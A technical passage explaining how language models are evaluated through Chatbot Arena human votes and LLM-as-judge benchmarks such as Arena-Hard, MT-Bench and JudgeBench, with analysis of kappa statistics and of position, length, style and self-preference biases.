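Chiang and colleagues built Arena partly because the questions in fixed tests can end up in a model's training data, and because many complex tasks have no definitive answer. Arena's visitors bring new questions every day. They ask for stories, travel plans, recipes and relationship advice. An answer key can't show which of two good stories is better, but visitors can vote for the one they prefer. Voters also often know things no test-writer could, such as what they meant by the question and whether the answer helped.

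By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes on Arena in over 100 languages, with 77% of conversations in English. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports a later total of over 3 million votes. The voters chose to visit a site for comparing models, so they are not a random sample of AI users. In one large set of Arena votes from 2023 and 2024, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes.

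In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,634 Arena votes from April to July 2025 by topic. About 30% of the prompts were about programming and AI. Over 1,000 were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and voters still picked a winner in 79% of those comparisons, although the two replies were often nearly the same. In another 205 prompts, users asked how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", a popular trick question for language models.

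The mix of topics affects the ranking. Jung and colleagues ranked the models separately on each topic and compared each ranking with the overall one. The rank correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, but 0.70 for building web pages and 0.60 for data processing. None of the eight Claude models in the data made the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. MiniMax-M1 ranked 19th overall but first in mathematics. If Arena's visitors had included more data analysts, several Claude models would have had higher ratings without any change to their answers.

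Arena publishes separate leaderboards for some subjects and occupations, and one for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of the total. These are probably more informative than the overall ranking for someone with a particular use in mind, though each is based on fewer votes.

Tastes differ between people as well as between topics, but it is hard to say by how much. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) calculated a separate ranking for each of 115 active voters and compared it with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 using Bradley–Terry ratings and 0.43 using Elo, a chess rating system that updates after every game. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people.

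The evidence for that conclusion is weak. These voters submitted an average of 59 different prompts, and the data cover 20 models, so each model appeared in only about six of a typical voter's battles. Rankings based on so few results would differ a lot even if everyone had the same taste. The two methods also gave very different results on the same votes, which suggests that much of the disagreement is noise.

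### What voters miss

Early studies repeatedly found that people can prefer an answer without noticing that it is wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) reported that preference scores gave too little weight to factual accuracy, and that raters noticed fewer factual errors in assertively written answers. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave raters deliberately flawed answers, and the raters scored those with factual errors higher than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

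The models in those studies are now old, but Jung and colleagues found a similar weakness in the votes from 2025. They selected mathematics prompts with a definite answer, had two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, grade both replies, and kept the 2,143 prompts on which the two graders agreed. On 23% of these prompts, one reply was right and the other wrong. Voters chose the right reply in 74% of those cases, and in the rest they chose the wrong one or did not name a winner. The mistakes tended to involve complicated formulas or exact calculations, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

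Some of those apparent mistakes may be the markers' own, since two models can make the same error. The 74% figure is well above chance, so votes do carry information about correctness, but it is low for problems that a voter could check with a calculator. People probably do worse on questions that take expert knowledge to check.

Correctness can also have little influence on ratings because both models are usually right. Both replies were correct on 67% of the prompts, and voters still picked a winner in 56% of those cases. Winning and losing replies differed more than usual in how they explained the answer. Half of the winners were concise and 48% gave extra explanation, so no single style consistently won.

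A made-up example shows how these two facts combine. Suppose two models, A and B, answer 100 mathematics questions. Both are right on 80, only A is right on 15, and only B is right on 5, so A scores 95% and B scores 85%. When only one answer is right, voters pick it 74% of the time. When both are right, voters prefer B's explanation 60% of the time. If there are no ties, A wins about 44 battles and B wins 56, which puts B about 39 rating points ahead. If voters caught every error, A would still win only 47. Better raters would narrow the gap but not reverse it, because B's lead comes from the questions that both models answered correctly.

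Expert raters may not differ much from crowd raters. Chiang and colleagues found that votes from Arena's crowd agreed well with experts' choices. This agreement is good evidence that the crowd isn't voting at random, but experts asked for a preference may also reward a good explanation and overlook a mistake.

Disputed political and historical questions may have no correct answer for voters to choose. Jung and colleagues found 81 decisive votes in which one answer took a side and the other presented several views. The one-sided answer won 54% of these votes, too close to half to show a preference in so small a sample. A model's rating on such questions could depend on which political views are common among the voters.

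### When voters' standards rise

Choosing the left or right answer is a relative verdict, while voting "both are bad" is an absolute one, because the voter compares the answers with some idea of what is good enough. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether the two kinds of verdict stay stable over time. They used 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed, either because the developer had fixed the version or because the weights were public. Any change in the votes on such a pair had to come from the voters, their prompts or the platform.

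For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an overall share of 17.1%. It rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. But the ranking hardly changed. In 2024, when people cast 92% of these votes, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. It had fallen in the first months of the study, but those months had few votes and only a few early models.

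A simple model of the vote explains how this can happen. Suppose a voter would score two answers 6 and 5 out of 10 and accepts any score above 5.5. The voter picks the first answer. If the voter's standard later rises to 6.5, the voter will choose "both are bad" for the same two answers, although the first is still better.

Harder questions do not seem to explain the whole rise. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, it was still 1.63 points a month, and on easy, single-turn English prompts it was 1.30. Changes to the website did not explain it either. When they compared votes from the same network address over time, the rise was 1.90 points a month, and people who first voted later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The data did not include the text of the prompts, so the analysis could have missed some change in what people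 asked, but that change would have to be large to account for the whole rise.

By the formula, a typical model on the platform in August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Yet voters chose "both are bad" in 20.6% of all battles at the end of the period, compared with 19.4% at the start. The most likely explanation is that people got used to better AI. The votes end in August 2024, so nobody can tell from them whether standards have kept rising at the same pace.

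Absolute verdicts from different dates are therefore not directly comparable. If users reject 15% of a model's answers in January and 20% in April, the model may not have got worse, because users' standards may have risen. A developer can check by collecting votes on an unchanged model over the same months. When Chen and colleagues used other models' pairs to estimate the rise common to all models and subtracted it, the average increase in a model's rejection rate fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The unadjusted figure still matters to a developer who wants to know whether users are satisfied now, because users are still disappointed when an answer falls short of their higher standards.

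Judgments of which answer is better are safer for comparing models over time, but they cannot show whether any model is good enough. When Chen and colleagues calculated their ratings, they counted a "both are bad" vote as a tie, which gave each model half a win. Two equally matched models would therefore get the same ratings whether voters liked all of their answers or none.

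## How does an LLM judge score answers, and how consistent is it?

The prompt for an LLM judge contains a user's question, one or two answers, and instructions for marking them. A program reads the verdict from the judge's reply and combines it with hundreds of others into a score. LLM judges are attractive mainly because they are cheap. In 2024, testing a model on Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, cost about $20, while Chatbot Arena needed human votes on more than 10,000 prompts per model.

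### From a prompt to a ranking

Arena-Hard imitates Chatbot Arena but replaces its voters with a model. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) started with 200,000 prompts that visitors had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and non-English prompts, and sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities, such as being specific or needing expert knowledge. The researchers dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. The resulting 500 prompts are mostly technical problems.

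Testing a model takes five steps:

1. The model answers all 500 prompts.
2. A program puts each answer into a judging template beside the answer of a fixed opponent, GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4.
3. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo by default, writes its own answer to the prompt, compares the two answers and gives one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better".
4. The program swaps the two answers and asks again, which makes 1,000 verdicts in all.
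5. A Bradley–Terry calculation turns the verdicts into a rating for each model, and the ratings into expected win rates against the opponent. A heavy loss costs a model more than a narrow one.

To get a confidence interval, the program draws random samples from the verdicts many times and recalculates the win rate for each.

Three other well-known benchmarks use the same basic method with different prompts and verdicts.

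| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge compares | Verdict | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions, written by researchers | Nothing; it sees one conversation | A mark out of 10 for each turn | Average of 160 marks |
| AlpacaEval | 805 instructions from existing test sets | The answer and a fixed opponent's | Which is better | Win rate, adjusted for length |
| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena | The answer and a fixed opponent's | One of five grades | Win rate |

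MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories. In one question, the user asks for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. When Zheng and colleagues showed the judge the two turns in separate prompts, it had trouble finding the assistant's earlier reply, so they put the whole conversation into one prompt.

The fourth benchmark, *WildBench* (2024), differs mainly in its tasks. They come from real users, as Arena-Hard's do, but people also reviewed the final selection. A typical WildBench task sets several constraints at once, while many of AlpacaEval's instructions are simple requests, and about 20 ask for recipes.

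### Marking one answer or choosing between two

When there are many models, marking answers one at a time takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair. With twenty models, each prompt needs 20 marks, compared with 190 pairwise verdicts, or 380 if each pair is judged in both orders. Comparing every model with the same fixed opponent reduces the number of verdicts to nearly the number of single marks. But single marks can miss small differences between answers, and they may shift when the tester changes the judge.

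The scoring method matters more with some judges than with others. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 models on Arena-Hard's prompts and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. With GPT-4o as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.96 when models were ranked by their average marks and 0.95 when they were ranked by the judge's choices between their answers and a fixed opponent's. With Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.90. Weaker judges tended to give nearly every answer the same mark, so the averages did little to separate the models.

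The correlation was lower when the judge gave more detailed verdicts. It was 0.95 when GPT-4o only picked the better of the answer and the fixed opponent's answer, and 0.92 when it used Arena-Hard's five grades. For Llama 3.1 70B it fell further, from 0.90 to 0.81, possibly because weaker models are worse at following complicated instructions.

These correlations are all for models of very different strength. Gao and colleagues found that agreement with the human ranking dropped sharply for pairs of models within about 40 Arena points of each other. Developers often use LLM judges to compare two versions of the same model, which are close in strength, so the ranking is least dependable there.

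### Cohen's kappa

A percentage of agreement is hard to interpret, because two raters who never read the answers would still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose a person and an LLM judge compare the same 100 pairs of answers. They both choose the left answer 40 times and both choose the right one 30 times, so they agree on 70% of the pairs. Overall, the person chooses left 50 times and the judge 60 times. If their choices were unrelated, they would both choose left 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and both choose right 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40.

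Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. If both raters choose the left answer 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82%, and an observed agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

### Why 85% agreement became a kappa of 0.5

The largest test of LLM judges so far is *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), which collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges in March and April 2026. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons that people had also judged, the judges agreed with the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.511, with 84.9% agreement.

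Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.511 to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because MT-Bench has three possible labels (left, right and tie). But with that rate of chance agreement, kappa would be (0.849 − 0.333)/0.667, or 0.77. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 69%, which is far too high for three labels used about equally often.

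The two figures probably differ because they cover different comparisons. The agreement percentage leaves out every pair that the person called a tie, whereas the kappa appears to include them. For example, suppose a person calls 24 of 100 pairs a tie and splits the other 76 evenly between left and right. Suppose also that a judge never declares a tie, chooses each side half the time, and picks the person's winner in 65 of those 76. Its agreement is 86% without ties and 65% with them. Chance agreement on all 100 pairs is 38%, so kappa is (0.65 − 0.38)/0.62, or 0.44. Several judges in the audit have almost exactly this combination of scores.

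The original MT-Bench results point the same way. Zheng and colleagues reported agreement with and without ties, and kappa follows from their chance levels.

| First-turn answers on MT-Bench | Agreement | Chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, no ties | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 and a person, with ties | 66% | 33% | 0.49 |
| Two people, no ties | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |
| Two people, with ties | 63% | 33% | 0.45 |

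The drop from 85% to 0.49 is 36 points, close to the audit's average gap of 38.6. Counting ties accounts for 19 of those points, and correcting for chance accounts for the other 17. The audit is right that raw agreement makes a judge look better than it is, but it overstates the effect by about a factor of two.

A kappa near 0.5 is comparable to human agreement, since two people reach only about 0.45 on the same questions. Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from answers that are hard to tell apart, since GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. When raters who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its explanation, they called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%.

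When an LLM judge picks a winner between equal answers instead of calling a tie, these choices will mostly cancel out in a benchmark score. But a developer who uses single verdicts to decide which answers to keep would act on differences that people don't see.

MT-Bench is also a poor test for choosing between judges, because when 21 models were ranked as judges, the average gap between neighbouring scores was less than 0.01. The same models differed far more on *JudgeBench* (2024), which tests whether a judge picks the correct answer.

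### Repeating a verdict

Current judges are highly consistent when they repeat a comparison. Norman and colleagues had 17 of them judge the same pairs of answers three to five times, with temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at zero. Each judge's agreement with itself on MT-Bench averaged 0.94, on a scale that corrects for chance and where 1 means identical verdicts. Earlier studies they cite found that judges gave the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% of the time at a temperature of one.

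Having a judge score the same answers repeatedly can't reveal a bias that affects every run. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest reliability, at 0.99, but also the strongest tendency to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt.

### Position bias

The order of the answers can affect the verdict because the judge reads one before the other. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training data or the left-to-right way these models process text, but they tested neither explanation.

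In 2023, LLM judges often changed their verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice, then asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. Claude-v1 was inconsistent partly because it favoured the name "Assistant A", and its consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the two assistants. The test was harsh because many of the answers were practically equal in quality.

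The audit ran comparisons in both orders and measured position bias as the absolute difference between 0.5 and the share won by the answer in one position. Across the 21 judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.004, GPT-5.4 0.083 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125, so choosing a newer model or a familiar brand doesn't guarantee low position bias.

The highest values don't quite fit that definition. Qwen 3 8B changed its verdict on 18.9% of pairs when the answers switched places. Unless it also declared many ties, those changes could raise one position's share of wins to at most about 9.5 points above half, a bias of 0.095. The reported 0.192 looks more like the share of verdicts that flipped towards one position minus the share that flipped towards the other. The judges would rank in the same order under either definition.

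A judge can also have a low average bias and still change many of its verdicts. MiniMax M2.7 had a position bias of only 0.020, yet it changed 18.1% of its verdicts, nearly as many as Qwen. Its changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out. That is tolerable for a leaderboard, but the rate of change matters to anyone relying on single verdicts.

The usual remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the answers twice, once in each order. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the judge preferred the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded a tie, so a judge that always picks the first answer gives neither model an advantage. This doubles the cost, and when the two verdicts conflict, it doesn't show which answer is better. Choosing the order at random is cheaper and works well over many prompts. Adding three examples of good verdicts to the prompt raised GPT-4's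 consistency from 65% to 77.5%, but it made each verdict four times as expensive, and the examples could introduce new biases.

### Length bias

A longer answer can look more thorough even if it adds nothing. To test whether LLM judges favor such answers, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and inserted the reworded version before the original, so that every item appeared twice. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4.

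On AlpacaEval, developers could raise a model's win rate just by making its answers longer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) adjusts for length in a way similar to Arena's style control. It fits a formula that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then estimates how often the model would win if both answers were the same length. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98, according to *RainbowPO* (2024), a preference optimization paper that uses the benchmark.

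The adjustment reduced the problem but did not remove it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3 8B that could write to a requested length. Its adjusted win rate still ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length requested.

Arena-Hard added its own control for length and formatting. Without the control, Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 44.5 to 53.5 when Li, Chiang and colleagues told it to answer in more detail. With the control, the detailed answers scored 39.8 and the ordinary ones 41.7.

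By 2026, the measured effect of answer length on LLM judges' verdicts was tiny. In the audit by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, though they caution that they used only one judging prompt. The measure is also limited because it compares the judges' length preference with zero, not with people's preference. Arena's voters tend to prefer longer answers, so a judge that ignores length will sometimes disagree with them.

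*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared six LLM judges with human ratings on 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and on BigGen Bench, where people had marked answers against rubrics. Its statistical model assumes that people and judges respond to the same underlying quality, and estimates which features of an answer push the judge's score away from the human one. On both datasets, all six judges scored longer answers lower than human ratings would predict. On the Arena data, the coefficient for length ranged from −0.54 for GPT-4.1 to −2.05 for the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano. The judges also gave less credit than people did for creative and engaging answers, and more for bold text.

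This is consistent with the earlier finding that judges favored long answers. Suppose that, between two equally good answers, people choose the longer one 60% of the time and a judge chooses it 55% of the time. The judge has a length bias, but a smaller one than people do. Correcting the judge to 50% would make it fairer in one sense but worse at predicting human votes.

It is harder to explain why AlpacaEval's correction improved its match with Arena. Maia Polo and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-4-Turbo, AlpacaEval's main judge, so the choice of judge doesn't explain it. They note that their study compared single verdicts, while AlpacaEval's figure compares rankings of whole models. A few models with very long answers could distort a ranking even if the judge gives length too little weight in the typical comparison. They also used existing answers, so some quality of long answers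 other than length may explain the pattern. For technical prompts alone, the differences between judges and people were not statistically significant, though the sample was smaller.

### Self-preference

An LLM judge may favour answers that it or a related model wrote. One plausible reason is that training a model to write in a certain way also trains it to rate that kind of writing highly.

Early evidence that LLM judges favour their own answers was suggestive at best. In Zheng and colleagues' data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether self-preference existed. A proper experiment would need the same answer in two models' styles, and it is difficult to change an answer's style without changing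 its quality.

When GPT-4-Turbo judged Arena-Hard, it placed OpenAI's models slightly higher than human voters did and Anthropic's models lower. The 2026 audit did not measure self-preference, so there is no comparable estimate for its 21 judges.

The most common remedy is to use a panel of judges from different companies, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposes. When Li, Chiang and colleagues combined GPT-4-Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro, the bias towards OpenAI's models shrank and the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Gemini alone reached 0.95, so much of the gain may have come from adding a better judge. A panel can't correct a bias that all its members share, and the six judges in Maia Polo and colleagues' study had very similar biases.

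### The choice of opponent

Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval compare every model with the same opponent, which the testers choose. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried 22 opponents on a newer version of Arena-Hard with 750 prompts, 250 of them for creative writing. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

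When an LLM judge compares each model's answers with those of a single opponent, the choice of opponent can affect the ranking as much as the choice of judge, though testers usually put much more thought into the judge. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, Kendall's tau between the benchmark's ranking and Arena's human ranking was 0.58 when the opponent was Qwen3 32B and 0.32 when it was o3, the strongest model in the set. If there were no ties, the benchmark put 79% of model pairs in the same order as people did with Qwen3 32B as the opponent, and 66% with o3. Changing the opponent moved tau by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on which of five judges was used. Changing the judge moved it by 0.18 when every model was compared with every other.

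Many prompts fail to distinguish between models when the opponent they are compared with is very strong. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those models looked equally good. Only 45% of the comparisons against o3 gave different results for the two models in a pair, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative opponent. A very weak opponent causes the same problem because both models in a pair often beat it.

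This also limits how small a difference the benchmark can detect. If the better of two models wins 55% of the prompts that separate them, a tester needs 617 such prompts to identify it reliably. Getting that many requires a benchmark of 1,012 prompts at o3 Mini's rate and 1,372 at o3's, so 750 prompts are too few in either case.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend an opponent of medium strength, which has to change as the models improve. They suggest testing candidates on a small sample, and found that ten prompts were enough to identify the worst choices. With only two or three models, comparing every pair takes no more comparisons than adding an outside opponent.

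Choosing a better opponent model cannot make up for a judge whose preferences differ from people's. Even when DeepSeek-V3 compared every pair of models directly, the rank correlation (tau) with the human ranking was only 0.50, compared with 0.80 for the original Arena-Hard in 2024. The newer set of models may be harder to rank, and Arena's voters also ask about many things that the benchmark leaves out.

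### The choice of scale

Judges that give marks also need a scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models mark the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of marks are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if one rater is consistently more generous.

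| Scale | All six benchmarks | MT-Bench only |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

Overall, average human and model marks agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale. On MT-Bench, which marks out of ten, they agreed best on the 0–10 scale. Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, so these differences are too uncertain to support a general rule. The choice of judge made a bigger difference than the choice of scale. On the 0–5 scale, agreement with people was 0.82 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for Mistral 7B.

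A model that gave an answer 4 out of 5 did not always give it 8 out of 10 when the scale changed. Marks on different scales matched closely for judgements with a fairly clear basis, such as whether two sentences mean the same thing, with an average agreement of 0.94. On MT-Bench the average was 0.74, and for Mistral 7B it was 0.48.

The six models also agreed less with one another on open-ended questions. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of their average mark was 0.97 for sentence similarity but 0.63 on MT-Bench, where the students' average mark had a reliability of 0.90. Combining all six benchmarks gave the models a reliability of 0.94, which hides their lower reliability on open-ended questions, the kind testers most often give to an LLM judge.

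## Can an LLM judge tell a correct answer from a well-presented one?

A consistent judge can still be wrong. In the warfarin example, it could prefer Model Q's warm, tidy reply every time, whichever reply came first, even though Model Q advises taking ibuprofen. To test a judge's validity, researchers need answers whose correctness they already know, so they can check whether its verdicts depend on correctness or presentation.

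### False facts and sarcastic rewrites

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, changed Arena-Hard's judging prompt so that the judge compared each pair of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style before giving an overall verdict. They then calculated the correlation between models' scores on each criterion and their overall scores. Averaged over four judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness.

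In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues edited all the answers of the highest-scoring model and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Making one important fact false in each answer reduced the model's score by 13%. Rewriting the answers in a sarcastic tone, with instructions to leave the facts alone, reduced it by 96%. A model that started with a win rate of 40% would end with about 35% after the first change and less than 2% after the second. They concluded that LLM judges give more weight to style than to factual accuracy.

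The correlations are weak evidence for this, because the judge gave all six verdicts in a single reply. People who like something overall tend to rate every part of it highly, which psychologists call the halo effect. If a judge based its style score on its overall impression of an answer, the style and overall scores would match almost perfectly, even if that impression came from the answer's accuracy.

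There are signs that this happened. The prompt defined good style as varied and creative, without long lists or generic introductions. The published sample from the highest-scoring model opens with "What a fantastic idea!" and consists mostly of lists, but given the correlation of 0.999, this model must also have had one of the highest style scores. Feuer and colleagues also ran a factor analysis, which looks for ratings that rise and fall together, on 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgements. Correctness, completeness and style fell into one group with nearly equal weight. Correctness also varied somewhat on its own, so the judge wasn't just repeating one score for every criterion.

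The second experiment compares edits of very different sizes. In the published sample, a long plan for building a chatbot, the false version changes one sentence to recommend formatting the data inconsistently, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in nearly every line. The judging prompt also included a friendly tone as a criterion, so the judge had been instructed to mark sarcasm down. An answer with one error may still be better than the fixed opponent's answer, so it is hard to say how large the penalty for a false fact should have been. Human verdicts on the same edits would have helped, but the study didn't collect any.

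The experiment shows that a model could make a serious mistake in every answer and lose little of its Arena-Hard score, at least with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Looking authoritative didn't always help. Adding real but loosely relevant references to a model's answers cut its score by about half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

### Pairs with one correct answer

*JudgeBench* tests judges on pairs of answers that are similar in style. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and its answers were checked with a key or a program. The benchmark keeps the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and pairs a right answer with a wrong one. Because the same model wrote both, a judge gains nothing by favouring one model's style. Of the 350 pairs, 154 use questions from MMLU-Pro, 98 use reasoning puzzles, 56 use mathematics problems and 42 use programming problems.

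When the designers simply asked GPT-4o which answer was better, it was right on 50.9% of the pairs. With Arena-Hard's prompt, it reached 56.6%, which they described as just slightly better than random guessing. In 2026, Norman and colleagues gave the same pairs to newer judges in their audit.

| Judge | Original test, both orders | 2026 audit, one order |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.0% | 67.6% |
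| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 66.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | – |
| o3-mini, high effort | 80.9% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 96.4% |

The two columns use different scoring rules, which explains most of the difference for the judges that appear in both. In the original test, a judge saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if its verdicts conflicted. A judge guessing at random would pick the right answer both times on only 25% of the pairs, so GPT-4o was further above chance than it seemed. The audit counted single verdicts, where random guessing would score 50%.

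Suppose a judge can identify the right answer in a share k of the pairs and picks at random in the rest. Its expected scores are

both orders = k + (1 − k)/4

one order = k + (1 − k)/2

GPT-4o-mini was correct in both orders on 50.0% of pairs, which gives a k of one third. That predicts 66.7% accuracy in one order, close to the 67.6% in the audit. For GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts 71%, a little above the audit's 66.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96.4% under the same scoring rule as GPT-4o's 66.7%, so the rise reflects a large improvement in the judges.

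The top scores may be slightly too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 96.4% agreement should give a kappa of about 0.93 if the two labels are equally common, but its kappa was 0.84, probably because the percentage leaves out pairs that it called a tie. If those ties counted as mistakes, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 would both still score above 90%. Some of the newer judges might do better with built-in reasoning on, since the audit switched it off for several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In the original test, o3-mini's accuracy rose from 70.6% at low reasoning effort to 80.9% at high effort.

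A judge's agreement with people's preferences poorly predicted its ability to spot errors. Of the 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench's human votes but the second-lowest on JudgeBench.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

*JudgeBench* tested four models on both solving questions and judging which of two answers was correct. The two abilities were almost level overall, although picking the right answer sounds easier than producing it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6%. The gap varied by subject. GPT-4o judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly but solved only 59% of the problems, perhaps because a faulty step is easier to notice than to avoid. In programming, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 88% of the problems but judged only 64% of the pairs correctly.

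The designers also built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's right and wrong answers. On these, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The procedure selects questions that a model answers correctly only some of the time, and that model is a poor judge of answers to those questions.

The pairs contain mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024, on questions that the best judges of 2026 can probably answer themselves. The questions have also been public long enough that some may have been in those judges' training data. The 96% score is therefore good evidence that a current judge can find an older model's errors, but it is weak evidence of how Gemini 3.1 Pro would judge two answers to a problem that it solves only half the time. Developers face that situation when they use one of the best models to judge another. Building new pairs from a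 current model's answers would test this directly.

Swapping the order of the answers can give some warning that a question is too hard for the judge. In the audit, the median judge changed its verdict after a swap on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate was 7.7% on MT-Bench and 25.3% on JudgeBench. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed their verdicts less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench, as one would expect of judges that can answer the questions correctly. This check needs no answer key, but it misses cases where the judge is wrong in both orders.

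### Invariance and sensitivity

JudgeBench tests whether a judge can find a wrong final answer. Many errors in ordinary prose are smaller, such as a claim that goes slightly further than the evidence. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on this kind of error and measured two properties:

- Invariance is the share of harmless edits after which the judge's verdict stays the same.
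- Sensitivity is the share of meaningful edits after which the verdict changes.

A valid judge needs both sensitivity to errors and invariance to features that don't affect correctness, such as an answer's length or position. A judge that gave every answer the same score would be perfectly invariant but would have no sensitivity. Tests for position or length bias measure only invariance, so a judge could pass all of them and still overlook errors.

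Suppose a trial supports the sentence "The drug may reduce headaches in adults with migraine." Moving "in adults with migraine" to the front doesn't change the claim. Changing "adults" to "adults and children" widens the claim's scope, and removing "may" makes it stronger. Either of the last two edits makes the sentence claim more than the trial supports, so a judge asked about overclaiming should change its verdict.

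A language model wrote the edits, and three people labelled 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which was the original. Chen and colleagues kept 246 meaningful edits and 96 harmless ones that most annotators had labelled as intended. The judges graded the sentences on a scale, and the researchers used a cut-off to turn the grades into verdicts. They set each judge's cut-off to keep invariance at 0.90 or higher, so that no judge could appear sensitive just by changing its verdict often.

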